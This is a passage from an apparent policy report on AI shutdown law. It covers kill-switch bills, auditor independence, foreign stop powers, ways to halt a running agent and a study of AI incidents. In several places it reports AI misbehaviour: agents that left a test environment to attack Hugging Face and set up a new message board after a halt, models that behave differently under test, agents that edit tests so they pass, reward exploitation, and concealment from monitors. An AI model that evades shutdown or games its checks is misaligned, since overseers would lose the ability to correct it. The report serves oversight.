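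The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws on most points, so a ceiling would do little harm at first. The harm would come later, if states learned from an incident that the rules needed tightening and Congress did not act. The bill lets officials raise its coverage thresholds but not lower them, although lower ones will be needed as training gets cheaper. It lets state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers, which would help if the federal government lost interest, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. A floor seems the better choice. Congress could reduce the duplication by making states accept a federal audit for everything it covers.

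### How much can an auditor find?

Companies usually pay the auditors who examine them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

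The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this remedy. An annual auditor could not have any financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on the result. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem. But the developer would still choose its auditor and could replace it the next year.

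Government evaluators have a different problem with independence, because a president who wants a model released, or wants to punish its developer, could put pressure on them. Officials at the Commerce Department's centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Next Web reports that earlier in the year the White House pushed out the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

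A developer can limit an auditor's access even where the law guarantees it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could make its annual auditor work on the premises and forbid notes or copies. Some restrictions are reasonable, because thieves could target an auditor's laptop if it were full of attack methods. But OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in the attack on Hugging Face, and one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them at ten seconds each. An auditor who couldn't copy the messages would have to run search software on the company's machines, and might need the company's help to set it up.

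People who can do audits are also scarce, and developers recruit from the same small pool. The FRONTIER Act allows for this shortage. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed the first one with capacity to take on a client. If no suitable organisation applied, the requirement would never take effect.

Even a skilled evaluator with full access can miss an ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who makes 5,000 has more than a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers have also found that models can behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. A test that reveals a dangerous ability is therefore much stronger evidence than one that finds nothing, and a regulator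 should be slow to treat a report of no dangerous abilities as proof of safety.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also rely on employees to explain the records and point out what is missing. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

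The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to the way communication with METR, the evaluator that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was handled. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

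An outsider cannot judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. OpenAI may have had good reason to protect the information, since details of a model's weaknesses can help attackers. But the dismissals came less than four weeks after Altman committed the company to embedded evaluators. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably share less.

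SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the authority to act, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. A legislature could add approved evaluators to the list and specify what employees may show them. Staff would then know what they could share, and a company would have clearer grounds for acting against someone who shared more.

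## What do kill-switch laws and bills require?

A kill-switch law can let officials order a developer to stop an AI system, and it can require developers to maintain a working way to do so. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would do both. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Officials who read incident reports in California or New York cannot order the developer to stop the system.

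### What companies would have to build

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules within 90 days of enactment, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of 13 July, the rules must require each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference, so that the model produces no more outputs
- end users' access to the system
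- suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk
- shut the system down

If hundreds of new accounts started asking a model to map the computer networks of water companies, a company that can suspend a use pattern could block those requests without interrupting service for everyone else, but it would first have to recognise the pattern across many accounts. The bill does not define "shut down", so it is unclear what shutting down requires beyond stopping inference. It might mean removing the weights from the servers, or include halting any further training.

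The sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a capability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". But the July text only requires the Secretary to consider throttling, along with other partial measures such as disabling one of the model's abilities or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

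These partial measures matter a great deal to customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that ordered shutdowns raise concerns about business continuity. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent scans would much rather have slower answers or last year's version than no answers. Congress could reasonably require these partial measures.

The bill does not expressly require companies to test their shutdown mechanisms, though the Secretary could add this requirement by rule. The government's voluntary standards for shutting a system down would be due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the binding rules, so a company might have to build its shutdown mechanism before the standards are published.

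### From an incident to an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
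- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, a Reuters report (Rozen, 2026), describes a loss-of-control scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The general definition in the bill's July text is broader because it does not mention risk. It includes some serious examples, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but is not limited to them. Programming agents sometimes make a failing test pass by changing the test instead of fixing the program. Read literally, the bill could treat each such case as a loss of control that the company must report. The Secretary's response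 would have to be proportionate, so a changed test could not justify shutting a model down, but thousands of trivial reports could make a serious one easy to miss. Rozen's description would be a better definition than the bill's.

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Unlike the California and New York laws, the bill sets no shorter deadline for an imminent danger to life. Even with the power to stop a system immediately, the Secretary might therefore not learn of the emergency for two weeks, unless a victim, a journalist or an intelligence agency reported it first.

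The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement. The Secretary could issue an order only after a covered incident had occurred, so a credible warning would not be enough. But a system that hides its actions from a monitor has caused a covered incident even if nobody is hurt.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and telemetry (records of how the system operated), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. Officials would then check, for instance by inspecting the site. Keeping the weights lets investigators run the model again under controlled conditions to find out what went wrong. But a dangerous model would still exist, and someone could steal or restart it. The British and American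 bans on superintelligence provide for destruction instead.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The request would not suspend the order, and it would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill sets no expiry date for an order, and it sets no conditions for restarting the system.

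The suspension of Anthropic's models in June shows why rules for restarting a model are useful. According to Perez, access returned in stages, with the last stage on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the known way around the safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no test that a company in the same position would have to meet before its model could return.

### Would it have covered the events behind it?

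Broadband Breakfast reports that the attack on Hugging Face might fall outside the bill because it began during a test and because it involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

An exception for testing usually makes sense, because testers often tempt a model to deceive a monitor and should not have to notify the government each time it does. But OpenAI's agents had left their test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so a government lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agents reached the open internet. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such condition and that the evaluation was still running. Congress could settle the question by limiting the exception to behaviour inside the test environment.

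The other problem is the bill's test of revenue in the previous calendar year. The research model had no customers, and GPT-5.6, the other model involved, was not released to the public until July 2026, so it could not have earned any revenue in 2025. OpenAI would have had duties only if a court counted revenue from earlier products in the same line, and even then those duties might not have covered the research model.

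An order would also have come too late to prevent the intrusion, because Hugging Face had ended the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. An order could still have restricted further testing.

The sponsors also cited the June suspension of Anthropic's models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The emergency power probably would not have applied to that case either. Roll Call reports that, by Anthropic's account, the government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards. People might have exploited that weakness, but the model had not pursued a goal of its own or caused a disaster. Fable 5 had also gone on sale only three days before the order, so it had no revenue from the previous year.

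Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as Perez quotes it. The bill would partly meet this request with judicial review and a report to Congress, but it would not expressly require the Secretary to show the company the evidence.

### Could a company afford to disobey?

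A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's November report on its securities filing. That is about $185 million a day, so the larger fine would be about 11 per cent of daily revenue.

If an order stopped all of Anthropic's models, the company would lose about nine times as much revenue by obeying as it would pay in fines for refusing. Its net loss would be smaller, because idle models need less computing power. Assuming a shutdown saved costs equal to half the revenue, obeying would still cost about $92 million a day, more than four times the fine. Considering money alone, the company would lose less by ignoring any order that would stop more than about a fifth of its business.

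By contrast, a company just above the coverage threshold of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day, so even the smaller fine would exceed its daily revenue. A fine set as a share of revenue would avoid this imbalance. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover when a developer of a general-purpose model disobeys the Commission. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum would be about $2 billion, or roughly 100 days of the American fine.

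Companies would have reasons to obey besides the fine. The Attorney General could ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", presumably including an injunction, and executives who defy an injunction risk jail for contempt. Customers and investors might also leave a company that kept running a system the government had declared out of control. But a lawsuit takes time, and the bill contains no criminal penalties. The export-control law behind the June order allows up to twenty years in prison for wilful violations, which gave Anthropic a much stronger reason to comply quickly.

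The bill also contains an exception that could weaken it in an emergency. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is fair to a company that finds a broken switch during a drill. But if the switch fails when the Secretary orders a shutdown, the company could have 30 days to repair it without paying a penalty. Congress should exclude emergency orders from the exception.

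### The bills in Congress

House records list the bill as H.R. 9917. In late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Moran was its only cosponsor. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Otherwise it will lapse with this Congress's other unpassed bills. The sponsors could reintroduce it in the next House, which Democrats will control and where Lieu will hold his party's fourth-highest post, Broadband Breakfast reports. That should help it get a hearing, but it would still need approval from the Senate and the president.

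In September, John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that the bill would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, but the Senate blocked his request, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request, so the result does not show how many senators oppose a kill switch.

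At least one Republican colleague, Rand Paul of Kentucky, was hostile, and Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) covers his dispute with Kennedy. Stanciuc reports that senators in both parties had expected no AI bill to move, and the Hugging Face attack was evidently not enough to spur them to act. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia.

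### SB 1047's "full shutdown"

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative the developer controlled. Coverage did not depend on whether a model had customers, so the duty could have applied to an internal research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

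SB 1047 would have required developers to write down in advance the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown, taking into account that it might disrupt critical infrastructure. It would not have given officials a new emergency power to order one. Written conditions could have helped at OpenAI on 27 June, when on-call staff had to decide whether an alert justified stopping the evaluation, but only if the company had chosen sensible conditions and followed them.

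SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters, in some circumstances, to have their own means of shutting down a customer's work. A cloud company could then have acted if the developer was unable or unwilling to. The AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent duty. A law that combined SB 1047's coverage of training with the AI Kill Switch Act's power for officials to give orders would be stronger than either bill.

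The PAUSE Act, a much narrower Californian bill that also failed to become law, was clearer about when a system could restart. It covered companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. If a user expressed a credible personal crisis twice within 72 hours, the company would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. Such a rule is easier to write for one conversation than for a model with millions of users, but the larger bills could also have named someone to decide when a system may restart.

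### Stop powers already enacted abroad

The European Union, South Korea and Vietnam have enacted provisions for stopping AI systems. The provisions differ in who can act and what that person can stop.

| Provision | Who can act | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system for the deployer | When that person decides to intervene | The system in operation |
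| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | It has reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk | Its own use of the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | It considers the measure necessary | The availability of a general-purpose model on the market |
| Korea's 2020 informatisation law, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The system or the service |
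| Korea's AI law, Article 40 | The science minister | An investigation finds a breach of the law | The conduct that breaks the law |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | The developer or provider, or a state agency | A serious incident | The system |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a literal kill switch. Providers of high-risk systems must let human overseers interrupt the system with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. For a system that controls a machine, it might mean stopping with the brakes on. If an agent has made half of a series of bank transfers, either stopping immediately or finishing the series could do damage.

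No public authority can press that button. If a bank discovers that the AI system it uses to assess loan applicants may be treating some of them unlawfully, it must suspend its own use and inform the supplier and the national authority. The authority can order the system withdrawn or recalled, with a deadline of up to 15 working days. Other banks may keep using it in the meantime, unless they also have reason to suspect a problem. Perez points out that the Act specifies who must notify whom but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

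The stop button and the duty to suspend are both part of the high-risk rules that the Commission has proposed delaying. Under its proposal, they would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. On that timetable, neither binds anyone yet. The proposal did not postpone the Commission's power over general-purpose models, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

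Article 93 is the part of the Act most relevant to frontier models. It allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and refusing can lead to the 3 per cent fine. The power concerns a model's availability on the market, so it is poorly suited to a model that a company is still testing internally. A voluntary code of practice goes a little further. Developers that sign it promise to withhold or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, including the risk that humans lose the ability to shut it down, but each developer decides which risks are acceptable.

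Korea has the broadest emergency power. Under a 2020 law, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law only allows the science minister to recommend that companies build such a mechanism, so a company without one could argue that it had good cause not to comply. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, refers to the emergency shutdown only once, in a clause that funds research into how to implement it.

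Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly than any other national law Perez examined. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. State agencies may also require a suspension. During a transition period of 12 or 18 months, the authority may stop a system that was already running when the law took effect if it finds a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred, whereas Article 12 applies to new systems only after an incident.

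China's rules give regulators power over AI services, mostly for purposes other than controlling superintelligent AI. The 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, and regulators may suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem. Rules for human-like chatbots, in effect since July 2026, require a provider that finds a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Neither set of rules requires a developer to be able to halt training or shut down an unreleased model.

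### How thin is the existing law?

Seven instruments in Perez's survey have binding stop requirements: the EU Act, the two Korean laws, the Vietnamese law, the two sets of Chinese rules and one Californian law. Only the EU Act, Korea's 2020 law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a running system. The others provide for suspending a service, ending a use or ordering a company to stop breaking the law.

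California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. Other customers can keep using the system. The law has little to do with dangerous AI, and no American law in the survey requires a developer to be able to stop a dangerous model.

Seven out of forty is a low proportion partly because of what Perez chose to count. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem and contain no duty to stop anything. The survey also includes technical standards, international texts, company policies and the White House Accord, most of which could not bind anyone. Excluding these, the chatbot laws and the federal executive order leaves thirteen laws and regulations, seven of which have a stop requirement.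 Legislatures that regulate AI broadly have therefore included some kind of stop fairly often. Perez's more important finding is that none of the forty instruments provides for stopping an agent at several points at once, although its program and its model may run on different companies' servers.

### What developers promise

The leading developers' safety policies mostly concern what a company will do before it releases a model. Perez examined three, none of which commits its developer to maintain a way of shutting down a model already in use. Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 commits the company to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of the three competitive situations it describes. OpenAI's framework provides for halting further development of a model that reaches its "Critical"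 level of danger, until the company has specified sufficient safeguards.

OpenAI came close to its own limit in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but it continued developing Astra and released it less than four weeks later. OpenAI did not clearly break its promise, because it had only failed to rule out the danger, not confirmed it. But a developer that decides for itself whether it has reached a limit can usually find a reason to continue.

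Developers sometimes pause or undo training work without being told to. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had undone some of a model's training in February, after finding that the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its work was graded. It also disclosed that it had frozen some of its training environments in April. It had not announced either decision at the time. Without such disclosures, outsiders may not know whether a company has acted on a problem like this or ignored it.

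Stopping a model that runs on the developer's own servers is often technically simple, as Anthropic showed in June when it withdrew two models from all its customers. The safety policies lack a commitment to do this under stated conditions, to test that it works and to tell someone outside the company afterwards. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 is somewhat more practical because it requires developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version or turn features off, and how long this would take to reach every user. But Perez notes that the standard assumes the means of stopping exists and does not require anyone to build it.

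Microsoft went further in September 2026 with a draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code covers the model's behaviour, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act covers the company's equipment and duties. A developer would need both, because a model that accepts shutdown still needs a working switch, and a switch may fail if the model tries to get around it.

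## What does it take to stop a running AI system?

An agent is harder to switch off than a chatbot because its program and its model often run on different companies' computers, and its actions take effect in a third place. The German broadcaster DW explained in July that a kill switch would not be a physical switch and would disable or throttle several technical processes.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to restock its shops. The agent's program runs on a server that the retailer rents from a cloud company. For each decision, the program sends a request to a model that a different company, the developer, runs in its own data centre. The agent misreads a sales report and starts ordering a hundred times too much bottled water. By the time a manager notices, it has sent 30 of a planned 50 orders and paid deposits on ten of them. A second agent has read the orders and is booking lorries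 to collect the water.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene. The table applies them to the retailer.

| Place | Who controls it | What a halt does | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | The model produces no new instructions for this agent | The program carries out instructions it already has |
| Access to tools | Retailer | The agent can't use the ordering system | The program may retry, or send orders by email |
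| The server running the program | Retailer or cloud company | The agent's program stops | The model still serves others, and the program can start again on another server |
| The servers running the model | Developer | The model stops answering requests from any customer | The program keeps running, and orders in progress go through |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Nobody can use the processors | Under present law, chips already sold keep working, because export controls cover their purchase and not their operation |
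| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | The machines in that building stop | Machines elsewhere keep running, and the power cut may corrupt the logs |

None of these halts cancels the 30 orders or recovers the deposits. The second agent also keeps booking lorries until somebody stops it too.

Ways of halting an AI system differ greatly in how many other people they affect. If the developer shuts down the model's servers, every other customer loses the model too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on three families of models. Shutting down one family could therefore disable many unrelated products.

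The retailer would do best to start by cutting off the agent's access to tools, because it controls that access and the orders are causing the damage. It would also have to cancel every permission the agent has passed on to other agents, a point *Law at the Speed of AI* makes about revoking an agent's authority in general. Finally, it would have to find out which other agents have already acted on the bad orders.

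*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested how the timing and scope of a block affect a smart-home service. A planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with a corrupted entry, which led the assistant to send wrong commands to a lamp. Meanwhile, an unrelated agent was running two other devices. When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule prevented every wrong command. When the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, blocking the schedule made no difference, and an average of 13 wrong commands still reached the lamp. Blocking commands to all devices protected the lamp but also stopped the unrelated agent.

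Zhan and colleagues built a system that records what each agent has read, so it can halt only the work that bad data has reached. It blocked every wrong lamp command after an alarm and let an unrelated agent continue. However, they designed it for faulty agents, not for agents that adapt to evade it.

New agents can also resume what the old ones were doing. Zhan and colleagues report that, during the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, halting the experiments and wiping the repository that the agents used as a message board did not end the activity, because newly started agents built another board. The halt seems to have stopped the agents that were running at the time, but their successors could still communicate. Perez therefore describes the channel between agents as another place to intervene, in addition to the original six.

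### Reaching a safe state

Abruptly stopping an AI agent can itself cause harm. If a cloud company cuts off the server after the agent pays a deposit but before it records the payment, the agent may pay again when it restarts. If the agent also orders milk and bread for shops, the shutdown may leave them without stock within days.

Perez compares this problem with shutting down a chemical plant, which may contain hot, pressurised or reacting material. Simply cutting the power could cause an explosion or toxic release. Engineers therefore define in advance a safe state and the sequence of steps for reaching it. Sensors and valves bring the plant to that state automatically when a measurement crosses a limit and, in a common design, when power or a signal is lost. The retailer could copy this last feature by making the agent's permission to spend money expire every hour unless a separate system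 renews it.

In a reasonable safe state for the retailer, no new order could leave, staff would know the status of every existing order, essential deliveries would continue by another route, and nothing would restart on its own. The last condition is easy to overlook. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Stopped software can also start again, because cloud services often treat a stopped program as a fault and relaunch it.

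Railways also show why others need to know about a stop, since a stationary train endangers the one behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and place small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and, if no further signal came, assume danger. The retailer's second agent could follow a similar rule and wait whenever it cannot confirm that an order is still valid.

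The person who asks for a stop also needs confirmation that the request was received. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who can continue to a platform where people can get off safely. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. A manager who presses "stop" on an AI system and sees nothing happen might also do something rash, such as cutting the power.

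For the retailer, a sensible order of steps would be:

1. The retailer withdraws the agent's permission to order and pay, along with any permissions the agent has passed on, and pauses the second agent.
2. The program completes or cancels any payment in progress and holds the remaining 20 orders.
3. Staff copy the logs and the list of pending actions to storage that neither agent can change.
4. The cloud company stops the program and turns off automatic restarts, and the developer blocks the agent's account.
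5. The retailer cancels the mistaken orders and the lorries, and asks for its deposits back.
6. Staff check with suppliers that no more orders are arriving.

If the agent were breaking into other companies' computers, the retailer should cut it off immediately, even at the risk of losing some records and unfinished work.

Software can help with the cancellations. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback that returns an agent to a saved earlier state and carries out a compensating action for each effect it has already had. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes recording each action as "pending" before it happens, so that even an interrupted payment leaves a trace. The software then looks up the action that reverses each recorded one. If it finds none, it proceeds as if there were nothing to reverse, so it would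 skip all 30 water orders if nobody had listed a way to cancel them. Alerting a person would be safer, and a person may have to negotiate with the supplier anyway.

Investigators will want to know why the agent misread the report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of the model and every other part of the program, including the user's request, the standing instructions and the results that tools returned. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that the record should cover the agent's whole path to the incident and the origin of any outside data. The retailer and the developer each hold part of this record, so both have to save their share. Storing so much material in a tamper-proof form remains a research problem, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths*.

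### What has stopped harmful AI so far?

Perez's incident study is the best available evidence on how often anyone stops a harmful system. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, as it stood in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents to develop rules for classifying them. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classified the other 1,400 without seeing the other's answers, and Perez resolved their disagreements personally or by rules registered beforehand. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

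In 972 of the cases studied, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. For example, after a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of use within days, but the study did not count this as a stop.

Companies themselves decided on 76 of the 241 stops, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and 34 were cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system, the closest equivalent to a kill switch.

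According to the study, in 340 of the other 972 cases somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had set one up. Of these, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology.

For agentic systems the pattern reverses, with technology missing in 30 of 35 cases. This finding may not apply well to software agents like the retailer's, because they accounted for only six of the 30 cases, while fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots. In one case from 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky. The car had brakes but no system that recognised the danger in time, so an emergency button would not have solved the problem.

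Cases where a company quietly stops a system before it does harm are unlikely to appear in a database of reported incidents, so the true share of dangerous systems that are stopped could be well above 20 per cent. The two models' labels also matched only modestly, in 80 per cent of cases on what stopped the system and 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Those results score 0.46 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the two labels had matched and found that five needed correcting. The labels for system autonomy were among the least reliable, and the registered plan did not include the comparison of legal and technical gaps by autonomy.

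The study automatically counted deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because it reasoned that the law lacked a duty to remove them. Both models applied this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those 249 as technical gaps would reduce the legal share from 80 per cent to about 41 per cent. That would overstate the technical problem, because a platform can remove a deepfake once it knows about it. Still, the claim that law is the main obstacle depends heavily on how one classifies such content. The finding that most harmful systems keep running is more robust. Nothing stopped the system in 83 per cent of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

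The study offers little evidence about whether people could stop a superintelligent system, because it includes no such systems. Perez classes only two of its incidents as a system resisting. In 2022 a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political subject after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither looks like a system planning to avoid being switched off, a possibility discussed in a later section. Perez also found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible even in principle, but people could understand and outmanoeuvre these systems.

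In the study, the people and institutions that would have to stop a superintelligent system usually failed to stop systems that were not resisting, including 340 that they had the means to stop. A superintelligent system would probably leave them less time, so these ordinary failures are worth fixing whether or not one expects such a system to resist.

### Drills, spare channels and fallbacks

Perez proposes that before an agent goes into use, an interruption plan should bind everyone whose cooperation is needed to stop it. Regular drills are a natural extension, since an untested plan may not work. The retailer, the cloud company and the developer could run a copy of the purchasing agent with dummy orders, stop it without warning and time how long it takes to shut down. They would learn whether the agent kept any permissions, whether the cloud service restarted it, and whether anyone at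 the developer can be reached by phone at night on a weekend.

Shutdown drills should include partial stops, such as cutting off one group of customers. Rehearsing this might have better prepared Anthropic for the June order, which gave it ninety minutes to comply.

Practice also matters because people may not use a stop button that is right beside them. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One case is weak evidence that the campaign worked, but reminding people about a button takes little effort.

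A single channel for stopping an agent can fail when it is needed, so the retailer needs others. Its bank could block payments, and its suppliers could suspend its account. If two channels each fail independently one time in 20, both fail together one time in 400. But if both also depend on a login system that fails one time in 50, they fail together about one time in 45. Backup channels are therefore much more useful when they share as little equipment as possible. *Law at the Speed of AI* gives the example of Nvidia's Sentry, a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. According to the paper, Nvidia states that Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted area.

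More channels also give impostors more opportunities. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A system outside the agent should therefore check who is giving the shutdown command before carrying it out. Machinery that can injure people is an exception to this identity check. Perez wants equipment under an agent's control to have a manual stop that anyone present can use without a password, because the only person near an overheating oven might be a child.

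Stopping a system quickly doesn't undo an irreversible action it has already taken, so Perez also suggests delaying some actions. The retailer could hold any unusually large order for an hour before sending it. If the manager had noticed the mistake within that hour, no water order would have been sent. Similarly, banks could hold certain transfers and software could keep deleted files recoverable, except where the delay would itself be dangerous.

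Finally, an organisation needs a way to work without the agent. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, enough to assess urgent patients, authorise payments or supply water. They would also have to keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. For the retailer, the minimum might be staff who can order milk by telephone from a printed list of suppliers. Switching to another AI model would not be enough, because it might have the same flaw or fall under the same shutdown order. Staff also need to practise, since people forget how to do work that a machine has done for years. These preparations cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, but without them a hospital manager might reasonably refuse to switch off a system that is behaving dangerously, because patients would be worse off.

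## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and on what evidence?

The US government has already forced frontier models offline once, without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both for all users. The government and the company disagreed about whether the models were dangerous, and no statute specified who should decide or how much evidence they needed.

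### Eighteen days offline

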